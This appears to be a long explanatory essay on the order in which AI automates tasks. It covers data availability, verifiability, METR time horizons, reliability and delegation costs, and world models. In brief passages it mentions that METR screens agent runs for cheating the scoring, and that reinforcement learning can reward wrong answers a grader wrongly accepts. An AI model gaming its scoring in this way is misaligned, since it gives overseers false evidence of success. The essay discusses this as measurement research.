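A language model learns from examples, so it should learn a task sooner when people have recorded many examples of it. Programmers have put enormous amounts of code online, while plumbers have left no comparable record of what their hands do. Tacit knowledge is less of an obstacle when the finished product contains the skill. A model can learn from a good translation even if the translator could never explain the judgements behind it, but a repaired pipe shows much less about how the plumber repaired it.

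Go offers something close to a controlled comparison of how the amount of training data affects a task's difficulty. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of 352 machine learning researchers, conducted in mid-2016, shortly after AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. The paper notes that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while Lee had played perhaps 50,000. The survey asked when an AI system would beat the best players after training on only as many games as they had played, and respondents expected this to take another 17.6 years. Because the game is the same, the expected delay comes entirely from the limit on data.

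The main weakness of data as a predictor is that developers can make more of it. AlphaGo generated its own, and Erdil expects a mixture of paid human work and synthetic data to fill the gaps in research. A shortage therefore delays automation only where new data is hard to produce. Data is easy to produce where one program can attempt a task and another can score the attempt, so its supply partly depends on verifiability and on whether the work happens in software.

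Robots could help show whether physical tasks are hard to automate because data is scarce or because evolution has had so long to refine the skills they require. If a company collected as much data on household chores as there is on programming, and its robots still folded laundry badly, Erdil's claim that the brain has better algorithms for such tasks would look much stronger. If the robots caught up, a lack of data would explain the delay. Driving offers some evidence that data was the obstacle, though developers also improved their algorithms and sensors during the years of testing.

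### Verifiability

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt. In its simplest form, training moves the model's adjustable numbers $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[ R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) \right]$$

where $y$ is an attempt, $R(y)$ is its score and $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the model produces it. The expectation is an average over a great many attempts. A computer can run a program's tests or check a formal proof in seconds, at almost no cost. A lawyer may wait months to learn whether an argument persuaded a court. Narayanan suggests that this, rather than anything in biology, may be what limits AI in law: a system can't write millions of legal arguments and find out at once which were good.

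In 2025, the AI researcher Jason Wei coined the term "verifier's law" for the idea that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Nobody has a unit for either quantity, so the law is better read as a rule of thumb. Frey and Osborne had also expected computers to do well at tasks where people can easily evaluate success, but because they thought programmers would need clear criteria to write the rules. Erdil points out that clear criteria now matter because they make it easier to improve a model with reinforcement learning.

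Even when a task is easy to check, the model must sometimes succeed at it to learn from the check. Anyone can see whether a robot has folded a shirt, for example, but that helps little if the robot almost never folds one. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. With 64 attempts, this is about 47 per cent for a success rate of 1 per cent, but 0.6 per cent for a success rate of 0.01 per cent. If the check gives only a pass or a fail, the model in the second case learns nothing from nearly every batch of attempts. Pretraining on a lot of relevant text raises $p$, which may be one reason why reinforcement learning has worked so well for code and mathematics.

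Verifiability isn't necessary either. Models learned to write fluent essays although no program can check whether an essay is good. Pretraining needs no outside check because the text already contains the next word. The law is therefore more useful for explaining where models improved after they had learned to imitate people.

#### Using models as graders

Developers can also ask a language model to grade the attempts, for example by comparing a report with a list of requirements. This gives essays and legal memos a cheap score, which should weaken the advantage of code and mathematics. How much it does so depends on the grader's mistakes. Suppose a grader passes every correct answer and also passes a fraction $f$ of wrong ones. The share of passed answers that are actually correct is

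$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

With an illustrative $f$ of 5 per cent and a model that is right half the time, about 95 per cent of the rewarded answers are correct. If the model is right only 1 per cent of the time, the share falls to about 17 per cent, and training mostly reinforces wrong answers. Graders should therefore help most with work that models already do fairly well, and least with the hard problems where developers most need a score. Training can also raise $f$, because it rewards wrong answers that the grader accepts.

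People can change how verifiable a task is. Reviewers may take months over a mathematical paper, but a computer can check the same result quickly once someone has written it in Lean. The program confirms only that the proof is valid, not that the theorem was worth proving. Kirgis and colleagues tried agents on two research questions, and the results suggest a similar division within one job. The agents managed the engineering, where code either runs or fails. Experts had to judge whether the result was sound research, and they rejected it. Two cases can't establish the pattern, but verifier's law would predict it.

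For agentic tasks, how long a result takes to arrive can matter more than how hard it is to judge. A shop's profit is easy to read off the accounts, but a month-long attempt at running a real shop produces only one score, while thousands of attempts at fixing a bug can be scored in an afternoon.

### Work that already happens in software

If people already do a task on a computer, an AI system can do it without a body. Developers can run many copies of the system at once and undo the effects of a failed attempt. A coding agent that deletes the wrong file does no damage if it is working on a copy of the project, whereas a plate that a robot breaks has to be replaced, and each additional robot costs money. Software also records what people do, which provides training data, and MCP tools can connect a finished system to the programs a company already uses.

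This property partly overlaps with data and verifiability because it makes data easier to collect and results easier to check. It also makes it easier to go from a successful test to actual use. A firm can give a coding agent access to its code in a day, while somebody would have to build, transport and insure a robot plumber. This is probably one reason agents are concentrated in software work.

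Many tasks done largely in software are still hard to automate. Much of a senior manager's work happens in email and video calls, but there is little data on how good managers decide, and the results of a decision may take years to appear. Telephone banking runs entirely on phone lines and databases, but the 2016 respondents clearly weren't ranking tasks by whether the work happened in software. They expected AI to take 8.2 years to match human telephone banking operators, compared with 5.6 years for folding laundry.

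### How the forecasts turned out

The 2016 survey covered 32 milestones. A milestone counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it within a year if it chose to. Respondents expected 20 of them to become feasible within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026. Levermore (2023) checked all 32 in February 2023 and judged that 10 had been met, while the forecasts implied about 9 by that date.

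He also calculated a Brier score, the average of $(f_i - o_i)^2$, where $f_i$ is the forecast probability and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and forecasting 50 per cent for every event scores 0.25. The respondents scored 0.21. When Levermore shuffled their dates at random among the milestones, the score worsened to 0.31. He did this only once, but the result suggests the respondents knew something about the order of progress as well as its overall speed.

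The table shows nine of the milestones, with forecasts from Grace and colleagues and outcomes from Levermore. The last four columns are rough judgements.

| Milestone | Forecast for even odds (years from 2016) | Met by February 2023? | Old skill? | Plentiful data? | Cheap to check? | In software? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | 3 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
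| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 5.6 | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Beat the best StarCraft players | 6 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transcribe noisy, accented speech | 7.8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Write simple Python programs | 8.2 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 9.8 | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Win at Go with a human's number of games | 17.6 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
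| Match the best in the Putnam mathematics contest | 33.8 | No | No | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 43.4 | No | No | Partly | With formal proofs | Yes |

Levermore found that text generation and coding had advanced faster than the respondents expected, and games and robotics more slowly. The amount of available data explains most of the difference. The internet is full of text and code, but little data exists for teaching a robot to do laundry. Several of the games milestones deliberately restricted data, including the one on Go and another that allowed only 20 minutes of practice at Atari games. Transcription was automated early even though hearing is an ancient skill, which suggests that the availability of data matters more than how long ago a skill evolved.

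None of the four properties explains why the Angry Birds milestone looks hard. The game is recent, runs in software and keeps its own score, and a system could play it any number of times. The most likely reason seems to be lack of effort. *atari early*, a post by one of the survey's authors, mentions that the Angry Birds contest's website cited the survey as pressure to do better. Levermore counted only what laboratories had publicly done, so a milestone that nobody cared about would look hard. This supports Narayanan's view that the record partly reflects what researchers find worth working on. The record also depends on judgement, since *atari early* treats one Atari milestone as met early, while Levermore counted both Atari milestones as unmet.

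The largest forecasting error became apparent after Levermore's review. The respondents gave AI a 50% chance of proving publishable theorems by about 2059, but OpenAI's manuscripts of October 2026 come close to that milestone or may already meet it. They may fall short because the milestone requires a system to choose its own theorems and to succeed routinely. OpenAI also warned that results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026). The Putnam forecast of 2050 was almost certainly far too late as well, since contest problems have known solutions and are easier than new research.

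Verifiability explains AI's progress in mathematics better than the amount of data does. Mathematical papers and textbooks were already plentiful in 2016. Progress came once developers had language models good enough to solve some problems and could then use reinforcement learning on answers that a program could check. The evolutionary age of the skills involved also helps explain which tasks AI automated first. The respondents expected robots to fold laundry 28 years before AI matched the best Putnam contestants, but Moravec's argument implies the reverse order.

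Smaller forecasting errors mean less, because the answers depended on how the question was worded. In one of Levermore's examples, respondents put even odds on an AI-written top-forty song in ten years. When the question was instead how likely this was within ten years, the median answer was 27.5 per cent. Asking about jobs instead of tasks makes an even larger difference. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey in the series, gives 2042 as the date for even odds that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2098 for the automation of every occupation. The researchers don't know why the two dates are so far apart.

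Later surveys moved some expected dates earlier and others later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey from late 2019 in which researchers expected several near-term milestones sooner than the 2016 respondents had. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Of 18 tasks compared with 2016, 15 had later expected dates and 3 had earlier ones. Some of this shift is probably an artefact, because the survey kept asking about tasks that AI could arguably do already, such as writing simple Python.

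Changes in the forecasts for occupations fit Moravec better. In 2016 the respondents thought AI researchers would be much harder to replace than surgeons. They gave even odds of replacing AI researchers only after 80 to 124 years, depending on where the respondents had studied. By 2023 the forecast date for AI researchers had moved earlier, while those for truck drivers, shop assistants and surgeons had moved later. Yet the 2023 respondents still placed publishable theorems among the most distant tasks, along with wiring a house. Wiring a house takes dexterity, has produced little data and can't be done in software, so all the properties except verifiability suggest that the theorems should come first. Three years later OpenAI had published its manuscripts, while house wiring was still work for electricians.

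## Long tasks, reliability and the cost of checking

Proving a theorem and wiring a house both take many steps, and a simple calculation suggests that AI should be slow to automate any work of this kind. If each step succeeds with probability $p$ and every step has to succeed, a task of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p^n$. An AI system that gets 99 per cent of its steps right would finish 37 per cent of 100-step tasks and almost no 1,000-step tasks. At 99.9 per cent it would finish 90 per cent of the 100-step tasks. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, reasoned in much this way in a 2023 talk, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive model produces its output one token at a time.)

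The same formula also gives a reason for optimism about long tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve it for the number of steps $H_s$ that a model can complete with success rate $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For a success rate of 50 per cent, this gives about 7 steps when $p$ is 90 per cent, 69 steps at 99 per cent and 693 at 99.9 per cent. The last improvement would be hard to detect in a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer. So if long tasks are hard only because errors compound, AI could go from failing at them to completing them quite soon after it becomes nearly perfect at short ones.

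### What happens after a mistake

The formula assumes that a model is equally accurate at every step and never recovers from an error. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that needs no planning. They gave each model a list that paired common five-letter words with numbers. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts.

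Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors. The largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100 if the history was flawless, but they made more mistakes as the share of errors rose. Using a bigger model didn't help. A likely reason is that pretraining teaches a model to continue a text as it has gone so far, so a history full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely.

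This weakness can be fixed. Versions of Qwen3 trained with reinforcement learning to reason before they answer were no less accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also helped models do more steps in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't add up more than six numbers in one turn, while GPT-5, which reasons first, managed 2,176 with at least 80 per cent accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 came next with 432. Adding numbers is much simpler than real work, where the plan may also be wrong, so these figures show only that carrying out a known plan isn't necessarily what limits a model.

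The assumption that models never recover matters more for agentic tasks. A programmer who breaks something usually finds out from the next test and fixes it. Suppose an agent makes an error in 1 per cent of its steps but notices and repairs nine errors out of ten. Only 0.1 per cent of its steps do lasting damage, and it finishes 90 per cent of 100-step tasks instead of 37 per cent. Compounding errors are therefore a much bigger obstacle in work where mistakes stay hidden.

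### How METR measures time horizons

Real tasks rarely come with an agreed number of steps, so researchers usually measure their length by how long a person needs to complete them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), a paper from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the best-known such measure, the 50% time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model succeeds at 50% of the time.

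METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. It then gives an AI model tools, runs it in a loop six times on each task, and looks for runs in which the model cheated the scoring. Finally, it fits a curve to the results:

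$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for a task, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can run. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR counts only work that can't easily be split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task.

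*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives most of the figures in the table. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from METR's older set of tasks, and the last figure in the table is a lower bound.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
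| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Added May 2026 | at least 16 hours |

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks and estimated that it had doubled every 131 days since 2023.

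The most recent estimates are much less certain than the trend. When METR added Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR can estimate a model's horizon only if the model fails enough tasks, and the best models now fail very few. For Claude Opus 4.6, the confidence interval already ran from 5 to 66 hours.

The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. It could still change if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which has not been tested.

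Doubling an AI's time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress at every length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. The early growth from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier to achieve than growth from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

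#### What the tasks leave out

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's tasks differ too much from real work to support forecasts about jobs. A program scores all of them, none involves working with or against another agent, and very few carry heavy penalties for mistakes. METR had listed these differences itself. It also reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when the scoring considers the whole result instead of what an algorithm can check. The objection shows that a 12-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do 12 hours of an employee's work. It is a weaker objection to the claim that AI can now do much longer software tasks than before, because that claim is about change over time on one set of tasks.

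Horizons also depend heavily on the subject. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measure to areas such as self-driving and using a computer. Growth was exponential there too, but the horizons were very different, and METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI mentions a calculation that would have given chess computers horizons of hours or days in the early 1990s, which nobody could have used to forecast when computers would write software.

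*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. Some of the new tasks are much longer and more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that needs judgement. For instance, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. So even in AI research, a task's length doesn't fully explain how hard it is for models.

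### The half-life model

A 50 per cent success rate is too low for many uses, so it would help to know how much shorter a task must be for an agent to succeed more often. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed an answer in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He supposed that an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of human working time that a task contains. Its chance of success then falls like the quantity of a radioactive substance:

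$$P(t) = 2^{-t/T}$$

$T$ is the 50% horizon, which in this model is a half-life. Setting $P(t)$ to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of $T \log_2(1/0.8)$, or about $0.32\,T$. The 99% horizon is about $0.014\,T$, so an agent with a five-hour half-life would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about four minutes.

Claude Opus 4.5 doesn't fit the half-life model. Its 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes implies an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes. Kwa and colleagues had already found that other models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, while Ord's formula implies a factor of about three. Agents fail more often on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than a half-life curve predicts.

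In February 2026 Ord changed his mind and concluded that an agent's risk of failure declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, objects that this doesn't follow, because the same curve of success against task length can arise if the risk is constant within each task but differs between tasks. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and 10 hours on the rest. It would complete 47 per cent of two-hour tasks. If every task had the same half-life, an agent with that success rate would complete 22 per cent of four-hour tasks, but this one completes 38 per cent. At four hours it fails nearly all the tasks in the hard group but still completes 76 per cent of those in the easy group.

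METR's data suggest that tasks of similar length differ in how reliably a model completes them. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the older tasks. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

Zhao uses repeated runs to separate the two explanations. If the risk per minute is constant within each task, and the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, succeeding twice at one task should be as likely as succeeding once at a task twice as long. For the leading models, two successes were typically about as likely as one success at a task only 1.3 to 1.4 times as long. If anything, this suggests that the risk rises as the work goes on, as it would if errors compounded. The result could also arise because difficulty for AI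 grows faster than the time people need.

The evidence is fragile. On the newer set of tasks, the result for the leading models disappears if only tasks that people actually timed are counted. Zhao is also the preprint's sole author and reports that AI assistants did much of the mathematics. Even so, the preprint shows why we can't tell from METR's curve whether agents become safer or more dangerous to rely on halfway through a job.

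### Workers' ratings of longer tasks

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), an MIT-led study, found a much weaker effect of task length. People with experience of an occupation rated AI answers to tasks from it. The preliminary results use 17,205 ratings, covering more than 3,000 O*NET tasks and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. The study included only tasks that involved text and for which GPT-4 judged that a language model could save at least 10 per cent of the time they take.

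GPT-5 turned each task into specific cases of about 150 words, and models answered in no more than 700 words. One case was to design a nine-month leadership programme for a manufacturer with 1,200 employees, which would take a person about a week. Raters, who weren't told that the answers came from AI, scored each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see it. A score of 7 or more meant that the answer was at least minimally sufficient without edits.

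Overall, 60 per cent of the answers met that standard. The fitted curve was

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = 1.09 - 0.31 \log_{10} T$$

where $T$ is the time a person would need. From a success rate of 60 per cent, making the task ten times longer lowers success by only about 8 percentage points. When Mertens and colleagues fitted METR's original data, the slope was $-1.08$, which would lower 60 per cent to about 34. In most groups of occupations they found no statistically significant effect of length at all.

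The two results can both be right because they concern different kinds of long task. METR chooses tasks that can't be split up, such as tracing a fault through a complex system, where each step depends on earlier ones. Mertens and colleagues suggest that a steep slope reflects such chains of dependent steps. A week's work on a leadership programme, by contrast, may consist largely of separate pieces of writing, so a mistake in the section on mentoring needn't spoil the one on selection.

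The survey also leaves out much of what makes long tasks take so long. Each prompt contained all the information needed, and the models didn't have to open files, consult anyone or carry out what they proposed. The survey limited answers to 700 words, whether the task would take a person an hour or a week. The raters judged a plan for the leadership programme, which nobody ran. By the definition used here, most of this wasn't agentic work, so the study doesn't show that agents can keep working for a week.

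Its results also depend on the standard of quality. In the second quarter of 2024, the best models produced minimally sufficient answers 50 per cent of the time on tasks that take people about three hours, far above the 8 to 15 minutes that METR found for models of that time. When answers had to be of average quality, the task length at which models succeeded half the time fell to nine minutes. Even with the lower standard, the models didn't reach 80 per cent on tasks longer than about five minutes at any point up to the third quarter of 2025. When the success rate falls only slowly as tasks get longer, models can complete some long tasks early, but they become highly reliable late, even on short tasks.

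### When delegation pays

How reliable an agent must be depends on what happens when it fails. Suppose a person would charge $200 for a task. An agent can attempt it for $10, checking the result costs $25, and a person redoes the task if the agent has failed. With an agent that succeeds with probability $p$, the expected cost is

$$10 + 25 + (1-p) \times 200$$

This is less than $200 when $p$ is above 17.5 per cent. An agent that fails four times out of five is still worth using, because its attempts are cheap and the check catches every failure.

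Now suppose the check misses one failure in five, and each miss costs $2,000. A failure then costs $0.8 \times 200 + 0.2 \times 2{,}000 = 560$ dollars on average, and delegation pays only if

$$35 + (1-p) \times 560 < 200$$

or when $p$ is above about 71 per cent. In general, with a human cost $H$, a run cost $A$, a checking cost $C$, a share $m$ of failures missed and a loss $L$ from each miss, the threshold is

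$$p^* = 1 - \frac{H - A - C}{(1-m)H + mL}$$

If running and checking the agent cost as much as doing the task, no success rate below 100 per cent is enough.

The same agent can meet one threshold and miss the other on the same task. At $100 an hour, the $200 task takes a person two hours. A curve through METR's two horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 puts its success rate at about 63% on software tasks of that length. The expected cost of using the agent is $110 if the check is perfect, which is less than the person's $200, but $245 if the check misses a fifth of the failures. This is one reason not to treat a 50% or 80% horizon as the point at which AI can take over a kind of work.

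Retrying is a cheap fix when the check is good, but it helps only if the outcome varies between runs. GPT-5 failed a third of the tasks on every run, so each extra run on those would just add $10. Knowing in advance which tasks those are would be more useful than retrying, because a person could then do them from the start.

The calculation is unfair to AI in one respect, because it assumes the person never fails. Epoch AI notes that METR's human testers succeeded only about half the time on one-hour tasks. But some of them lacked the right expertise, and the pay encouraged them to guess quickly or give up. An employer who already has a competent person for the job shouldn't expect them to fail that often.

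METR has also begun to measure costs directly. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement for the same money. Below that budget, the agent is cheaper. METR first tested the metric on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that each 1 per cent gain in speed cost about $2,500 when people did the work, but it considers this figure very uncertain. Six models had horizons between $0 and $3,300.

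Checking mattered even in this test, which is scored by time. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to have made progress, but when METR verified the results, it found only random noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1 and 1.5 per cent.

### Why some short tasks stay with people

Epoch AI's essay asks why people still write their own emails if AI can do hour-long tasks. Part of the answer is reliability. In early 2025, METR estimated that the best model would succeed half the time on tasks that take people about an hour, but 80% of the time only on tasks that take them 15 minutes. Extending the same curve to 99% gives less than a minute, although METR has too little data at that level for a trustworthy figure. These task lengths have grown a great deal since then, so reliability can explain less of why people still do such work themselves.

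Costs that don't shrink with the task are a more lasting obstacle. Suppose someone can write an email in ten minutes, at a cost of $10. If a model drafts it for 10 cents, but the person spends six minutes explaining the background and reading the draft, delegation pays only above a 61 per cent success rate, even if the person catches every bad draft. If the explanation and reading take ten minutes, it never pays. Now suppose a programming task would cost $1,000 for a person to do, while a model run costs $50 and existing tests keep the cost of checking to another $50. If the tests catch every failure, delegation pays above a 10 per cent success rate. These prices are invented, but a long task does leave much more room for the costs of handing over and checking.

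Setting up the system costs money too. If a firm spends $5,000 on connecting a model to its email and customer records, and saves $2 on each message, it needs 2,500 messages to break even. Mertens and colleagues think similar "last-mile" costs could hold back smaller firms in particular. So a short task is a good candidate for automation when it comes up thousands of times in much the same form, but not when each case needs its own explanation.

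Replying to an email often requires context that a model doesn't have. The essay describes some emails its author received, including an enquiry about a possible job and a follow-up to an earlier conversation about a project. To answer the first, a model would have to know whether he wanted the job and when he was free. To answer the second, it would have to know what was said in the earlier conversation. Giving it access to his calendar is easy, but giving it the conversation could require people to record their meetings routinely, which would raise privacy problems.

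Treating a job as a list of separate tasks ignores how the tasks depend on each other. A ten-minute email may depend on an hour-long meeting, and whoever attended the meeting already has the background. If that person has to explain it to an AI system each time, automating the email saves little time. If the system also took part in the meeting and kept track of the project, writing the email would take almost no extra work. Tasks that share background in this way may therefore stay with people for a long time and then move to AI together.

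Some long tasks are easier to separate from the rest of a job. A well-described software bug can come with the code, its change history and a set of tests, so an agent can start with much of what it needs. But METR notes that the human completion times it reports are closer to those of a new hire or freelance contractor than to those of someone who knows the project. An employee who wrote the faulty code might fix it in ten minutes, while a newcomer would take two hours, so the employee would have little reason to delegate it.

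## Gathering data, building world models and executing plans compared

Another way to predict the order of automation is to sort work by kind instead of by how long it takes. On one such view, AI automates gathering data, building world models and executing multi-step plans before other work. These three also seem to follow a natural order, because people usually learn the facts, predict what would happen if they acted, and then act.

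Suppose a company that sells lunch boxes is considering one for children. An employee first gathers data by collecting competitors' prices, customer reviews and the safety rules for children's products. She then builds a spreadsheet that predicts how many boxes the company would sell at each price, and how a rival's discount would change that. The spreadsheet is a world model because it predicts the effects of the company's own actions. Finally, she executes a plan by ordering stock, publishing the product page, buying advertising and cutting the price if sales are slow.

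The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper that introduces a test for AI agents, divides agentic intelligence in much the same way, into exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. The three-part claim leaves out goal-setting, which is the owner's job at the lunch box company.

### Gathering data

A web-research agent is a language model that can use a search engine and a page reader. To find rivals' prices, for example, the model writes a query, reads the titles and extracts in the results, and opens a few of the pages. It copies the prices into its notes. If one is missing, it tries a narrower query or the rival's shop. When the notes seem to answer the request, it writes up the result with links.

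BrowseComp, a widely used test, measures this with questions whose short answers are hard to find but easy to check. Steel.dev, a site that collects the scores developers publish, ranks GPT-5.6 Sol first with 92.2 per cent. Another table it cites lists the same model at 90.4 per cent, so a gap of a point or two between models means little. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many developers' models, ran the test itself in August 2026. Its best result was 89.0 per cent, from Claude Opus 5 with Perplexity's search engine and a limit of 25 search turns. Anthropic's figure for that model is 90.8 per cent, so the developers' scores seem roughly right.

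A market study is harder than a BrowseComp question, which has one answer that an agent can usually recognise on finding it. Nobody can tell the agent how many companies sell children's lunch boxes, and the finished list doesn't show whether any are missing. Even an agent that finds each of 20 rivals with 95 per cent probability will miss at least one in about 64 per cent of its studies. The quality of sources also matters more. Ten websites can repeat one press release, and a rival's claim that its box never leaks is advertising. On BrowseComp, an agent is penalised for trusting a bad source only when that leads to a wrong answer.

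Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes an informal trial in early 2026, in which a researcher gave Claude Opus 4.5 the questions and results of a forecasting survey and asked it to write an article. The model left out some of the questions and gave an unsupported explanation of why forecasters had underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test. After two rounds of feedback, with about forty comments, the article still had so many small errors that the researcher would rather have rewritten it from scratch. One person's trial with a model from 2025 is weak evidence about current failure rates. Still, the model omitted material it already had, so better searching alone wouldn't have fixed the problem.

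#### Data that nobody has recorded yet

Searching can only find what someone has already written down. The company may also need to know whether a six-year-old can open the lid, and no web page will have the answer for a box that doesn't exist yet. Someone has to make samples, give them to children and watch. An AI system can write the questionnaire, invite parents by email and analyse the replies, but it can't hand over the samples without a body or a person to help.

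The boundary depends partly on what equipment is already in place. A supermarket till already records every sale, so an agent with access to the records can study shoppers' behaviour as easily as it searches the web. Where there is no till, camera or sensor, somebody has to install one. Collecting new data also takes as long as the events themselves, so the company has to wait a school year to find out whether the hinge survives one, however fast its software is.

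Gathering data includes some of the easiest work to automate and some of the hardest. As with other tasks, the difficulty depends on whether the work happens in software and how quickly a result arrives.

### Three things people call a world model

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term "world model" surprisingly ambiguous. Researchers use it for video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations and actions together. Some would even say that any policy (a rule for choosing actions) implicitly contains a world model. For questions about automation, it helps to separate implicit models, learned simulators and written models.

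An implicit world model is information inside a trained network that lets it predict what will happen. For example, a language model pretrained on product reviews may be able to predict that parents will complain about leaking lids, although no file in the system lists that fact. This world model forms during training without anyone asking for it, and people can't read it directly.

A learned simulator is a network that developers train specifically to predict what happens after a given action in a given situation. MuZero's model of each game it plays is one example. The lunch box company could in principle train one on its sales records and use it to predict the effect of a 10 per cent price cut.

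A written model is one a person can read and correct, such as the employee's spreadsheet or a program with stated equations. It is the only one of the three that an ordinary customer would ask for as a piece of work. Pretraining has produced implicit world models for years, but this is no evidence that AI can build a spreadsheet the company should rely on.

In one such task from Epoch AI's trial, the researcher asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to recreate an interactive version of an economic model with more than forty parameters. The agent had the published paper, the original web page and descriptions of the graphs. It quickly produced a working website, but many of the site's predictions differed greatly from those of the original model, and the site had no way to compare different settings. Epoch AI estimates that a person who knew the paper would need several days for the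 task.

Economists had already decided what the model should contain, so the agent didn't have to. For the lunch boxes, someone would have to decide whether it matters that children lose them and parents buy replacements. A model that leaves this out can run without errors and still give the wrong sales figures.

### Whether acting well requires a world model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model. In his view, a machine can act intelligently by reacting to what it senses, without learning to predict anything. If he is right, AI could automate the execution of plans without building world models.

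*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is impossible for agents that are good at a wide enough range of multi-step goals. In the proof, the environment has a finite number of states, and taking a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability $p$. The agent sees the whole state, always has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other. Its goals are sequences of up to $n$ subgoals, or choices between such sequences. For each goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent.

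Under these assumptions, anyone who can observe what the agent does when given different goals can estimate each of these probabilities with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose an action's true success rate is 50 per cent. If an agent achieves at least 90 per cent of the best possible success rate ($\delta = 0.1$) on goals with 101 subgoals, its model's error for that action is at most 7.5 percentage points. With 1,001 subgoals, the limit falls to 2.4 points. If the agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible rate ($\delta = 0.9$) on goals with 1,001 subgoals, the limit is 7.1 points. Even an unreliable agent must therefore have learned a fairly accurate model if it can pursue goals with enough subgoals.

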